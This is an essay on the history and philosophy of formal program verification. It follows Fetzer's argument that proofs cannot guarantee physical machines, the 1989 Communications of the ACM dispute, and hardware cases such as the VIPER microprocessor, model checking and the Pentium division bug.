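People don't always use the better description, because it can be awkward. In *Program and Code* (2022), the computer scientist Reiner Hähnle gives the example of a Java procedure that returns i + 1. With mathematical integers the result is always one more than the input, but with Java's integers an input of 2³¹ − 1 wraps around to −2³¹. This is still easy to specify, but Hähnle finds multiplication with wraparound surprisingly difficult to specify and even harder to verify. Most verification tools therefore let users work with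 unbounded integers, although this is generally incorrect. What a proof establishes about a program therefore depends on which integers the proof assumes.

### A chip that fails

Now suppose that the proof uses the right integers, and the program searches the array 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 for the number 5. After the first pass, low is 4 and high is 7. A memory fault then flips one bit of low, from 100 to 110 in binary, so low is now 6. The program calculates mid = 6, finds 8 there, sets high to 6 and returns 6. The caller finds 8 at position 6 and concludes that the array does not contain 5, although 5 is at position 5.

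Neither the program nor the proof needs correcting here. The *Left* part of the invariant, which requires every element before low to be smaller than x, became false between two instructions. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that a variable changes only when the program assigns it a new value.

A description of a machine can allow for faults. In SIFT, three processors performed each task and the system used the majority answer. A proof can show that the majority is right if at most one of the three is faulty. Engineers then need evidence that two processors will rarely fail together, which they get by measuring how often processors break and looking for causes that could affect several at once. This assumption is much safer than assuming that one processor never fails, but it is still an assumption about physical objects, and a proof that removed it would need another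 such assumption in its place.

A mistake in the design of an adding circuit, by contrast, affects every chip of that type, and a proof about the design can reveal it.

### Down to the logic gates

Bevier, Michael Smith and Young replied that the difference between a machine and its mathematical description almost disappears if the description is detailed enough. They wanted to describe software and hardware down to the logic gates, the tiny circuits that make up a processor. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 only if both inputs are 1. They admitted that physical gates don't always behave like their mathematical counterparts, but considered the difference small enough to make Fetzer's objections "inconsequential". They argued that anyone who denied all connection between a physical AND gate and the mathematical function would have to deny that mathematics can usefully describe anything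 in the world.

J Strother Moore, a pioneer of mechanical proof, wrote that such a verification establishes that "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified". Fetzer quoted this with some amusement in *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), a message to an online discussion group. Moore had called the claim startling, and Fetzer wrote that it would be "welcome news" to sports car manufacturers and cruise missile commanders. Charlie Martin, the programmer Fetzer was arguing with, answered that the same statement about engine parts would be a tautology.

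Moore's statement isn't a tautology, and both men underrated it. A computer can give wrong answers even when every gate works perfectly, because someone wired the gates together wrongly, the compiler mistranslated the program, or the programmer made a mistake such as writing low := mid. A proof of Moore's statement rules out all of these errors.

The remaining assumption is about very simple things. An AND gate has two inputs, so there are only four combinations to test, whereas nobody could test binary search on every array. The gate also has to work at high temperatures and after years of use, but engineers can measure whether it does.

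In their reply, Bevier and colleagues described verification as a physical science that makes highly accurate predictions. They did not try to refute Fetzer's claim about certainty, and the reply does not refute it. Whether the gap is small enough to ignore also depends on the number of gates and what is at stake. With a million gates, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a year, the chance that at least one fails is about one in a thousand. That risk may be acceptable for a payroll system, but NASA wanted a far smaller one for a ten-hour flight.

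### Verification as applied mathematics

Barwise thought the defenders had given up too much when they called verification a science instead of mathematics. Applied mathematics is mathematics too, and it works. People prove theorems about a mathematical model of a bridge or a planet, and if the model fits, they learn something true about the real thing. They usually can't prove that the model fits. Their evidence is that its predictions keep coming true, which can justify great confidence but not certainty.

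Barwise attributed much of the dispute to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, the failure to distinguish a mathematical model from the thing it models. Mathematicians naturally ignore the difference while working on a proof, but they have to remember it when the proof is finished. Barwise thought Fetzer was clear about this distinction for computers and Fetzer's opponents were not. Their theorems were about models of computers, but when pressed they wanted their work to be about the real machines.

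Barwise also accused Fetzer of the fallacy of treating formal proofs as the only genuine proofs. Formal proofs are a recent invention, and mathematicians had proved theorems for thousands of years without them. Barwise regarded them as models of real proofs, and not very complete ones. In an ordinary proof, a mathematician can prove one case and say that the others follow by symmetry, but Barwise knew of no formal system with a general rule for this. His objection is fair, but it matters less for verification, because a tool can write out the other cases and have a proof checker check each of them.

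Barwise saw no special reason to distrust mathematics about computers. People build computers and understand them well, so their models of them are better than most. He added that if the axioms are only approximately true, the conclusions will also be approximately true, as long as the world is "continuous enough".

That condition often fails for software, as Parnas had pointed out in 1985. Unbounded integers are an excellent approximation of 32-bit integers, since the two agree on every sum up to 2,147,483,647, but at the next number they differ by more than four billion. Engineers do build tolerance into gates. A gate treats one range of voltages as 1 and another as 0, so a slightly wrong voltage usually does not change the answer. This is a good reason to trust a description in terms of gates, but it does not support a description of the same computer that leaves out the size of its integers.

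Hähnle uses "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes, and he accuses Fetzer of confusing the two. He argues Fetzer showed that nobody can verify code and wrongly inferred that nobody can verify programs. The charge is partly about words, because Fetzer reserved "program" for what Hähnle calls code and accepted deductive proofs about logical structures.

Hähnle's more important claim is that very few errors enter on the way from program to code, and that computers detect and correct many faults in memory and communication. If so, Fetzer's gap exists but is small. But the evidence for that has to come from experience with computers, as Fetzer said. Hähnle also writes that researchers are well aware of the gap. The blogger egdaylight disagrees and is convinced that the vast majority of researchers have not taken Fetzer's simple objections seriously.

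### An airport landing program

In a September 1989 draft, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, McCarthy made a different complaint about the debate. He argued that people were confusing two kinds of specification, which he called illocutionary and perlocutionary. The names come from the philosophy of language, where commanding someone to do something is an illocutionary act and getting them to do it is a perlocutionary act. The speaker's words determine whether a command was given, but its effect also depends on the listener.

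McCarthy's example is a program that does part of the work of an airport control tower. It receives requests to land. It can detect whether an airplane has landed and left the runway or is too close to the one ahead, and whether a pilot has acknowledged an instruction. It can clear a pilot to land, or tell a pilot to slow down or follow another airplane.

An **illocutionary specification** concerns only the program's inputs, its outputs and the data it keeps. For example, it might require the program to clear an airplane to land only after receiving a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this requirement is a purely mathematical question, and one can answer it from the program's text and the rules of the programming language. A **perlocutionary specification** concerns the program's effect on the world, in this case that the airplanes land safely.

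McCarthy suggested using both kinds and proving a connection between them. A simple version could go like this. Suppose the program meets the requirement about clearances, and assume that

- the signal arrives only if the previous airplane really has left the runway,
- pilots land only when the program has cleared them, and
- no other airplanes use the runway.

Under these assumptions, two airplanes are never on the runway at once. Any two airplanes that use the runway must have been cleared by the program, one after the other. The program cleared the later one only after receiving the signal that the earlier one had left, and by the first assumption, the earlier one really had left.

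If a pilot mishears an instruction and lands without clearance, there may be a collision even though the program met its illocutionary specification. A person reviewing the proof can see which assumption failed, and could have asked beforehand what pilots do when the radio is bad. Smith worried in 1985 that designers would prove facts about signals and never write down what they assumed about the world. McCarthy's proposal requires designers to write these assumptions down, but the assumptions can still be false, and for pilots there may be no good theory from which to prove anything.

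The distinction doesn't by itself answer Fetzer, because the gap he describes is between the program and the computer that runs it. A faulty chip could send out a clearance that the program as written would never produce, so it is uncertain whether a running computer meets even an illocutionary specification.

McCarthy separately listed five ways a verified program can still go wrong. The machine can fail, the manual can describe it incorrectly, the compiler can contain an error, the verifier can be faulty, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted. He thought further proofs could help with the manual, the compiler and the verifier, and remarked that people would be much better off if machine failure were the usual reason programs fail. He gave no figures, but if he was right, Fetzer based his pessimism on the least troublesome item on the list.

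Barwise also thought the worst problems lay outside the machine. He distinguished the correctness of a program from that of a whole computer system, which has to work among people. Proving anything about the system requires a model of its surroundings and users, including what the users believe about the program and want from it. Barwise wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. The danger was greatest in the applications that worried Fetzer, such as air traffic control and missile defence.

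### A specification that nothing can violate

Peter Ladkin, who also answered Smith, believed he could refute Fetzer in a few lines. Ladkin (2019) set out the argument, which he had never managed to publish, in an email to a system safety mailing list. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, and the proof takes one step.

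For example, suppose a computer's specification is "at every moment, the red light is on or it is not on". Any computer meets this specification, even one with a broken chip, so one can prove with certainty that a physical machine running a real program meets its specification. According to Ladkin, Fetzer's error was to leave specifications out of the argument.

The example refutes the claim that nobody can prove that a program on a physical machine meets a specification. It does not refute Fetzer's claim that program verification cannot be a general method for guaranteeing a program's performance, because meeting this specification guarantees nothing about the program's performance.

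The counterexample extends only to specifications that no possible hardware fault could violate, because people can prove only these with certainty about a physical computer. If a fault could make the machine return position 6 when the number is at position 5, for example, then no proof from the program's text can exclude that behaviour. Faults could violate nearly everything that users want from a program. Bringing in specifications, as Ladkin wanted, therefore makes Fetzer's thesis more precise, but most of it still holds.

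### From no certainty to little value

None of the replies shows that a proof can make anyone certain about what a physical computer will do, and most of the respondents had no wish to show this. Martin quoted a 1982 verification textbook, according to which confidence in a program ultimately depends on believing that the right physical actions will follow. So Fetzer's central thesis is true, but it was not new to people in the field.

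Fetzer's argument does not imply that there is little to gain from trying to prove programs correct. That conclusion requires the extra premise that a method is worth little unless it gives certainty. By that standard, testing programs and doing calculations for a bridge would also be worth little.

Fetzer later denied that he had drawn this conclusion. In *Editorial Process Verification*, he wrote that people should not pursue verification "in the false belief" that it can guarantee performance. In 1990 he said he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. His warning was sensible if he meant only that people should not expect a guarantee. Martin had read the 1988 paper several times and still thought it presented verification itself as fatally flawed.

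Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers the argument valid only against someone who wants to abandon testing. Some people held that position, or nearly did. According to Martin, Hoare had written that a program with a proof needs no more tests, and McCarthy's 1989 draft still described the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases. The bit that flipped in the binary search shows why abandoning testing is a bad idea, since a test on the actual machine might reveal a bad memory chip, which a proof cannot do.

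Tests can't replace proofs either. Paulson compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. A test drive gives little protection against such a fault, while a proof about the design could rule it out.

The journal's editor had invited John Dobson and Brian Randell to comment on the dispute. Barwise reports that they proposed a more modest description of a proof, as showing only that certain kinds of error are impossible. The value of such a proof depends on how common the other kinds are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and that everything a proof leaves out (the chip, the surroundings, the wording of the specification) adds a risk of 0.01%. A sound proof of the program then removes about 99% of the total risk. If the things it leaves out carry a risk of 1% instead,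 the same proof removes only about half. Some risk remains either way, so Fetzer's thesis holds in both cases, but it provides no way to determine which one applies.

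## The 1989 dispute in Communications of the ACM

In March 1989, six months after Fetzer's article, *Communications of the ACM* printed a letter from ten researchers under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and told the editors they had failed the public by publishing it. The dispute lasted about a year and was often rude. By the end, Fetzer and one of his angriest critics agreed on almost everything about what proofs can do.

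### Three charges

Several of the ten knew the limits of proof from experience. Susan Gerhart had collected errors in published proofs and helped NASA review the verification of SIFT. Peter Neumann and Friedrich von Henke worked at SRI, which had done that verification. Donald Good had built Gypsy, a system for writing programs and proving them correct, and David Gries had written a textbook on developing programs together with their proofs. Nancy Leveson studied accidents caused by software.

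Fetzer's ten critics first accused him of attacking a straw man. He had claimed that verification aims at an absolute guarantee of what a program will do on real hardware, and they replied that he had cited nobody who had published such a goal.

They also thought he misunderstood both verification and the role of mathematics in engineering. He had written, for example, that assembly language programs do not lend themselves to verification, and he seemed unaware of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware.

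Third, they objected to his conclusion, which they took to be that verification is useless because it gives no certainty. They pointed out that the same argument would condemn any method that studies a program without running it, along with most of theoretical computer science.

Fetzer answered "The Gang of Ten" in the same issue. On the first charge, he said that Hoare and Dijkstra had made the claims he was attacking. On the second, he admitted that his sentence about assembly language "may be literally false", but insisted that such programs are no easier to verify than others. He dismissed the work on compilers and operating systems because he argued that these are physical things too. However, a proof about a compiler's text still removes one source of error from the running system.

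His answer to the third charge was better. He denied having called verification useless. He accepted that his position undermined results throughout computer science, but only where people misunderstood what those results meant. If he was right, the problem was not specific to program verification.

### How the article got into print

Peter Denning, the journal's editor in chief, explained how the editors had handled the manuscript. They could have sent it to John Rushby, who was responsible for articles on dependable computing, or to Rob Kling, who covered the social aspects of computing. They chose Kling because Fetzer had presented the manuscript as mainly about verification and social processes. Kling obtained reviews from four well-known computer scientists and took Fetzer through four rounds of revision. Denning noted that this was more than the ACM's rules required.

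The editors clearly took trouble over the review, but they may have chosen the wrong reviewers, whom Denning did not name. Fetzer's main argument was about machines rather than the social processes discussed in the 1979 paper, so Rushby looks like the more natural choice of reviewer. A specialist would probably have asked for more references. McCarthy complained that neither paper considered the verification literature in any detail, although he thought that whether to require this was a matter of editorial taste.

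Denning also announced that Rushby was organizing a special section to present the field's best work to all readers. The section may never have appeared. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport 2012), a reading list on the philosophy of computer science, includes 14 letters from 1989 about Fetzer's article but no such section.

The first reply to Fetzer's article appeared six months after it, but the journal handled another controversial piece differently. When Dijkstra gave a talk in February 1989 attacking the way universities taught computing, the editors invited colleagues to write short critiques and gave Dijkstra the last word, as the introduction to *Teaching Computing Science* explains.

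### Was it a straw man?

The ten described the field's aim as building systems whose developers "will be willing to stand before the public" and take responsibility for them, and added that nobody had yet achieved this. Hoare had claimed far more in 1969, when he wrote that a program's text reveals all the consequences of running it. Fetzer was therefore attacking a position that one of the most famous people in the field had actually taken. But Hoare had made an exception for hardware failure, which already conceded part of Fetzer's point.

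Other authors had conceded much more by the 1980s. In a 1985 chapter, Good listed reasons why a program proved correct in Gypsy might still misbehave. The specification might be wrong or incomplete, a lemma assumed without proof might be false, and the verifier, the compiler or the hardware might malfunction. He wrote that the mathematical approach "offers no absolutes". Charlie Martin, Fetzer's online opponent, quoted this passage in 1990 alongside the one from the 1982 textbook, and said both came from books he could reach from his desk.

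The ten were right that Fetzer misrepresented the field as it was in 1988, and one of them had described the same limits in print three years before he did. They were wrong, though, if they meant that nobody had promised certainty. Fetzer later said that he had attacked only Hoare's position, not the whole community, but his title was "Program Verification: The Very Idea", and many readers thought he was attacking program verification itself.

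The ten had warned that uninformed readers might take Fetzer's article seriously, and in January 1990 one did. Stevenson (1990), in *Reasons why you don't prove your programs are correct*, had asked users of Usenet, a network of online discussion groups, for their excuses. The programmer Joshua Levy replied that program provers were not available at any price, and cited Fetzer's article as grounds for doubting that anyone could ever write one. Gypsy already existed, and the article's argument about physical machines gives no reason to doubt that such tools are possible.

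### Dobson and Randell

In April 1989, the journal printed "Program Verification: Public Image and Private Reality", a commentary by John Dobson and Brian Randell. According to Barwise, they blamed verifiers for overselling their work and Fetzer for failing to distinguish the reasons why something is so from the usually weaker reasons people have for believing it.

Dobson and Randell thought Fetzer had criticized proofs for failing as explanations when they were meant as evidence. When a computer running binary search returns the right position, for example, the explanation lies in its circuits and the electrical signals passing through them. A proof that the program is correct is a good reason to expect the right answer, even though it does not cause the computer to produce it.

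The complaint about overselling was fair, and some verifiers shared it. In Stevenson's discussion, Ian Sutherland, who had managed a verification project, blamed "overly zealous advocates". The complaint about Fetzer was less convincing, because he had already allowed, under what he called relative verification, that a proof could serve as uncertain evidence about a machine. But he had said very little about how strong that evidence could be.

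Dobson and Randell also held that nobody can prove that a program will execute correctly, only falsify the claim that it will. Dudley remarked in his letter to Barwise that "proof" and "correctness" then have rather weak meanings, perhaps new to mathematicians, and that people should be clear about this. Much of the anger might never have arisen if verifiers had been clearer about these meanings from the start.

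### Eight theses on Usenet

Two of the ten, Mark Ardis and David Gries, debated Fetzer at the ACM's 1990 Computer Science Conference. The thesis was that formal verification should be the "principal methodology" for assessing the reliability of software, in every phase of software engineering. According to Fetzer, Ardis and Gries disowned the thesis. Martin agreed with them, and reported that staff at Computational Logic, a company that specialized in verification, had moaned when they saw the wording.

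Fetzer and Martin were meanwhile insulting each other on Usenet, at one point over the spelling of "asinine". A reader told them to stand in opposite corners until they cooled off. On 26 February, Fetzer (1990) tried to draw something useful from the quarrel by listing eight theses, T1 to T8, in *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*. Martin replied the same day that he could disagree with "effectively none of it". Ralph Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, rejected the first five altogether.

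| Thesis | Fetzer | Martin | Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Formal proofs can give an absolute, conclusive guarantee of how a program will perform | False | False | Badly put |
| T2: Formal proofs can give only relative, inconclusive evidence of how it will perform | True | True | Badly put |
| T3: Formal proofs should be the only method of assessing reliability | False | False | Disagrees |
| T4: They should be the main method | False | False | Disagrees |
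| T5: They should be one method among several | True | True | Disagrees |

The other three theses concern what counts as verification. T6 requires a formal proof, T7 a proof sketch, and T8 only deductive reasoning. Fetzer considered T6 false and T8 true. He considered T7 debatable because much depends on whether somebody has to write the sketch down.

Martin placed his own work somewhere in the middle. He proved his programs by hand, in about as much detail as good mathematical prose, and found that machine-checked proofs were often too detailed to follow. He was tempted to argue that a hand proof checked by several others is a formal proof, but proposed leaving that argument until the following week.

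Johnson objected that T2 is not simply the denial of T1. Nothing guarantees a program's performance absolutely, and testing certainly does not, but that does not make proofs "inconclusive" in the ordinary sense of the word. Johnson would not waste time on an experiment he knew would be inconclusive, whereas a proof does let people conclude that a program has no "dumb coding errors".

He was right about the word "inconclusive". Fetzer calls evidence inconclusive if there is any possibility of error, so a medical test that is wrong once in a billion times would be inconclusive. Most people would expect to learn nothing from an inconclusive test. Someone who reads T2 in that ordinary sense will think proofs are a waste of money, even though T2 in Fetzer's sense allows that proof is the best evidence available.

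Johnson rejected T3, T4 and T5 because he took "assess" to mean "measure". He wrote that verification makes software more reliable but does not measure how reliable it is. The proofs about SIFT, for instance, had not supplied the probability of failure that NASA wanted.

### How much weight to give proof

Even after both men had given up certainty and accepted T5, they could still disagree about how much proof and how much testing a program needs. Fetzer thought testing and prototypes become much more important when lives are at stake. In his view, people could run a Nintendo game checked only by proof, but not a radiation therapy machine. Martin agreed, and doubted that proof alone was enough even for the game, because a proof gives little evidence of whether players will like using it.

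But earlier that month, in Stevenson's discussion, Martin had also called it negligent to write life-critical software without proofs. Fetzer did not demand proofs in his message. Martin had the stronger argument, since higher stakes increase the need for both proofs and testing. NASA's target for the SIFT computer was so strict that no feasible amount of testing could show that the computer met it.

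Johnson wanted to divide the work. Specifications need testing more than anything else does, he wrote, and building a prototype is a way to test them. Verification then helps ensure that the code matches the specification. His example was an X-ray machine that had killed people, as he understood it, because an operator typed too large a number. He would have put a check in the one subroutine that turned on the beam:

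```
if power < X:
    turn on the beam
```

The program could then never ask for a fatal dose, whatever the operator typed, unless the computer's comparison itself broke down.

Leveson, who had been an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, answered an hour later that this story was wrong. The machine, the Therac-25, had released the correct amount of radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient. Investigators had so far found two errors in the code. The user interface was poor but was not the cause.

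Johnson's check would therefore probably not have helped. The limit X has to allow the power the machine uses in normal treatment, and the accidents happened at that power. A proof that the beam never exceeds X could be valid and the machine could still kill someone. The programmers needed a different requirement, that the beam comes on at that power only when the filter is in place, and they could write it only if somebody had thought of the filter.

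Steve Savitzky, another participant in Stevenson's discussion, had an example in which proof and testing would both have failed. In his first programming job, around 1965, he had to repair a program for solving polynomial equations. It worked on some very nasty test cases but gave hopelessly wrong answers to practical problems. The program repeatedly replaced the equation with one whose solutions were the squares of the old ones. It did this ten times, so a solution r became

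r^(2¹⁰) = r¹⁰²⁴

A solution of 1.01 grows only to about 27,000, but a solution of 10 becomes 10¹⁰²⁴. Even the 64-bit format that most computers now use for such calculations can only represent numbers up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

Savitzky told this story to Sutherland, whose project had built Ariel, a verifier for numerical C programs. Ariel could prove that a program would give results as accurate as anyone liked on a machine with sufficiently accurate arithmetic, but it did not show that any particular machine was accurate enough. Savitzky expected the faulty solver to pass verification, "bug intact". Sutherland replied that a verifier can be useful without catching every kind of error, and that his group was working on explicit limits. Both had a point, but the solver had already passed its tests, so the story doesn't support relying on testing instead.

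The discussion lacked figures. Martin wrote that he had proved programs of up to about 10,000 lines by hand and seen far fewer defects, but he called his small experiments only slightly better than anecdotes and was looking for money to do proper ones. He also pointed to Cleanroom, an IBM method that combined careful reasoning about programs with statistical testing. NASA was trying it out, and another participant, Scott Duncan, reported that the developers liked it, but their software had not yet gone into use. Nobody could say how many errors proofs would find that the same money spent on testing would miss, so a manager who accepted T5 would still not have known how much of the budget to spend on proofs.

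## From a disputed microprocessor to the Pentium bug, 1987 to 1999

While Fetzer and his critics argued, companies in Britain were selling a microprocessor called VIPER as mathematically proved correct. The Ministry of Defence had designed it for systems whose failure could kill people. The claim of proof led to a lawsuit. Yet by 1999 Intel, AMD and the builders of a Paris Métro line were using machine-checked proofs because errors had become expensive.

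### VIPER's four levels

John Cullyer, John Kershaw and Clive Pygott designed VIPER at the ministry's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) in Malvern. They kept it simple so that people could reason about it. It has no ordinary interrupts (signals that make a processor suspend its current task), and it stops when it detects an error such as an arithmetic overflow.

With the methods of the 1980s, nobody could prove directly that the circuits matched the specification, as MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, explains. The team therefore planned a chain of proofs through four descriptions of the chip, each more detailed than the one above. By 1989 the chain looked like this:

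| Level | What it describes | What connected it to a higher level |
|---|---|---|
| A: top level | How each instruction changes the memory and registers | – |
| B: major state | The stages of an instruction, such as fetching it from memory | A machine-checked proof (to A) |
| C: block model | The main components and the wiring between them | An unfinished machine-checked proof (to A) |
| D: gates | Every logic gate, in enough detail to make the chip | Simulation (to C) |

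*New Scientist* called VIPER "the mathematically perfect chip" in October 1986, three months before the first machine-checked proof about the microprocessor came out. The article's date comes from the references in *The fangs of the VIPER* (MacKenzie, 1991).

### What Avra Cohn proved

RSRE hired the University of Cambridge to check the upper levels by machine. Cullyer had already linked levels A and B in a pencil-and-paper proof that took three weeks. Avra Cohn redid the proof in HOL, a descendant of Milner's LCF, and described it in *A proof of correctness of the Viper microprocessor* (1987). The HOL proof took six months and more than a million inference steps.

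Cohn found errors that Cullyer had missed. For example, when VIPER fetched an instruction, level B tested whether the *previous* instruction was illegal, not the new one. Cullyer's proof had therefore reached a false conclusion. The chips did not have this error because nobody had built them from level B. The case is a fairly clean comparison of paper proofs with machine-checked ones, because Cullyer, a competent engineer, and Cohn, using a proof checker, had both worked on the same claim.

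The corrected proof did not cover the inner workings of the arithmetic unit, because Levels A and B use the same expression for it. The proof would still have been valid if the unit had subtracted whenever a program instructed it to add.

Level C does describe the arithmetic, but RSRE had supplied it partly as a drawing. Cohn had to turn the drawing into formulas, sometimes guessing from the names of the lines. She once swapped two lines, deduced plausible results, and noticed the mistake only by chance.

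She then worked out, in about seven million steps, what the block model does for every instruction, but did not finish comparing the results with level A. Some of the remaining comparisons would have been easy for a person. For example, to add two 32-bit numbers, level A first extends each to 33 bits by repeating its sign bit, then adds them and keeps the last 32 bits of the sum. Level C adds the original numbers and keeps the last 32 bits. Repeating the sign bit increases a number's value by 0 or 2³², neither of which affects the last 32 bits, so the two answers agree. But HOL had no library of facts about strings of bits, so someone would have had to build one.

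Cohn stopped in 1988, partly because, according to MacKenzie, finishing would take much more work for a "dwindling research interest". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted in 1979 that verifications would be too dull for people to bother with, and dullness did help to stop this one. But other cases in the proof were harder than the addition, and Cohn could not say whether they were right.

### What the word "proof" could not cover

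Advertisements for the VIPER microprocessor promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its specification. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn objected that nobody can prove anything about a chip or about what its designers intended, only about descriptions of them. Fetzer later used her paper to support his own argument.

Most of Cohn's complaints were more practical than Fetzer's. Level A does not describe what happens when an operator resets VIPER or when the memory fails to respond in time, so no proof that relies on level A can show that the chip handles these events safely, although safety was the reason for building it. Her analysis of level C also had to assume that nobody resets the chip mid-instruction. Cohn wanted anyone who called a device "verified" to state which description they had verified, down to what level of detail, and under which assumptions.

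She said she was no expert in reliability, but guessed that using such a chip to control something very hazardous was not yet significantly safer than using any other. She suggested that designers write top-level specifications that are easier for people to read, and that everyone involved work from the same description. VIPER's manufacturers and verifiers had apparently worked from different ones.

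### A review and a lawsuit

NASA asked Computational Logic, a Texas verification company, to examine the claim that VIPER had been proved correct. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". The only complete formal proof was Cohn's proof linking A and B, and the rest of the verification didn't depend on it because her later work went directly from A to C.

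The link between C and D relied on a kind of simulation that RSRE called intelligent exhaustion. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. A simulator that can mark the other input as "unknown" therefore covers two cases in one run. This method reduced the simulation of VIPER to somewhat more than 6,000 patterns, and it exposed design errors that ordinary simulation would have been unlikely to find. But nobody had proved that the patterns covered every case.

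The trick does not work for addition, because a carry can depend on every bit. Checking the carry from adding two n-bit numbers takes on the order of 2ⁿ⁺² patterns, which is 64 for 4 bits but about 17 billion for 32. RSRE therefore checked 4-bit slices of the arithmetic unit and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for how the slices fit together.

Brock and Hunt also noticed that level A never defines negative numbers, so a programmer could not use it even to prove that VIPER's addition instruction correctly adds two signed integers.

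Computational Logic was developing its own verified processor, so it had some interest in a harsh verdict. But Cullyer, who received a draft in 1989, repeatedly wrote "agreed" in the margin. Kershaw wrote a foreword to the published report. He remained confident that the design was correct, but accepted the argument made by Fetzer and others that, strictly speaking, nobody can claim a proof of a physical device. RSRE had put almost as much effort into guarding against breakdowns as into the design. For instance, a later version of VIPER could run in pairs, and both chips would halt if their results differed.

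Charter Technologies, a small English firm, had paid for licences to sell VIPER's software tools and a prototyping system. Sales were poor. Many buyers preferred processors whose bugs they already knew, and VIPER was too slow for many uses. By January 1991, only one defence project and a system for Australian railway crossings had adopted it. That month Charter took the ministry to the High Court. One of its complaints was that the ministry had misrepresented VIPER by calling it proved. The ministry contested the case vigorously, and Charter went into liquidation before a hearing, so the court never ruled on what counts as a mathematical proof.

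After the lawsuit ended, Martyn Thomas, who ran the software company Praxis, defended the claim. He wrote that hardly any mathematics has a fully formal proof, and that the "social" processes of proof were "good enough for me". Thomas was arguing that VIPER's informal checks might count as a real proof, although De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had used the same social process to argue that verifications did not. But an informal proof also has to cover every case, and nobody had shown that the 6,000 patterns did. The manufacturers also kept the gate-level designs secret, so few people could have taken part in that process.

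MacKenzie points out that nobody had found a bug in the chips themselves. In April 1991 the ministry nevertheless issued a software standard, Interim Defence Standard 00-55, that distinguished a formal proof from a "rigorous argument" of the sort found in scientific papers. It described a rigorous argument as no substitute for a formal proof, though it allowed exceptions.

### Searching every state

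VIPER's designers had also tried a newer method of checking the gate-level design. In August 1989, Pygott repeated the check on the latest version of the chip, using a tool based on work by Randal Bryant. The check confirmed the whole design except for the comparators, which had too many inputs. Bryant's method of representing circuits also helped make another technique, model checking, practical for industry.

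Model checking means searching all the states a system can reach. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, invented it independently in the early 1980s. Suppose two parts of a chip, A and B, share a channel. Each is idle, waiting for the channel, or using it, which makes nine combinations. One part moves at a time, from idle to waiting to using and back to idle. It may start using the channel only if the other part isn't.

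If both parts start out idle, the search reaches eight of the nine combinations. It never reaches the one in which both use the channel, so that collision is impossible. The user can also ask whether a part that waits will always get its turn. The answer is no, and the model checker shows why:

| Step | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle | waiting |
| 2 | waiting | waiting |
| 3 | using | waiting |
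| 4 | idle | waiting |

Step 4 is the same as step 1, so A can repeat the cycle forever while B waits. A designer can follow such a counterexample by hand, without reading a long proof or trusting the tool.

The main difficulty is the number of states. A circuit with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, far too many to list. But a short description can cover many of them. For example, "the first bit is 0" covers half. In 1986 Bryant published a compact diagram for such descriptions and fast ways to combine the diagrams. By 1990, researchers had used them to check systems with more than 10²⁰ states. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon University found errors in a published standard for keeping the memories of several processors consistent.

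Model checking suited chips well because a circuit has a fixed number of states, whereas a program's memory use may have no fixed limit. Engineers did not have to invent invariants, because the method searched the states automatically. Finding mistakes early also matters more for chips, since correcting one may mean making the chip again, while programmers can send out a correction. The method is exhaustive testing of a description of the system, so any mistake in that description carries over to the result. It also worked poorly for multiplication, where Bryant's diagrams grow exponentially with the number of bits.

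### Five wrong cells in the Pentium

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers and got inconsistent results. He traced the problem to Intel's new Pentium processor, which sometimes divided incorrectly. In the best-known example, the Pentium gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33373… instead of 1.33382….

The Pentium did division roughly as people do it on paper, one digit at a time, but in base 4 and with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Let d be the divisor and p what remains to be divided. At each step the chip looks up a digit q in a table, using the leading bits of p and d, and then replaces p by

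4(p − qd).

If the digits are q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, the quotient is q₀ + q₁/4 + q₂/16 + …. No digit is larger than 2 in absolute value, so the quotient can be at most 2(1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 8/3 in absolute value. The method therefore works only if p always lies between −(8/3)d and (8/3)d. This is a loop invariant, like the one for binary search, and the digits in the table must preserve it.

Five cells of the table contained 0 when they should have contained 2. They were at the upper edge of the permitted range. Suppose p is 2.6d:

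- With the correct digit 2, the next p is 4 × 0.6d = 2.4d, which is within the range.
- With the digit 0, the next p is 4 × 2.6d = 10.4d. The remaining digits can account for at most (8/3)d of this, so the answer must be wrong.

Intel said a faulty script had failed to copy the five entries into the chip's design. The table had only 2,048 cells, and an attempt to prove that each one preserves the invariant would have failed at these five. In 1996 several research groups published machine-checked proofs for this kind of division.

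A finished Pentium rarely reached the bad cells. Intel estimated that one in nine billion random divisions would go wrong and that a typical user would see an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers containing the chip, thought some spreadsheet users could see one every 24 days. Even if Intel was right, a million users would together see an error about every ten days. In December 1994 Intel offered to replace any faulty Pentium, and it set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

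Better tests might have caught the fault too. A Pentium could do nine billion random divisions in a few hours, and engineers could have compared the answers with those of an older chip. But this test requires a finished chip, and before manufacture engineers have to test a simulation, which runs many thousands of times more slowly.

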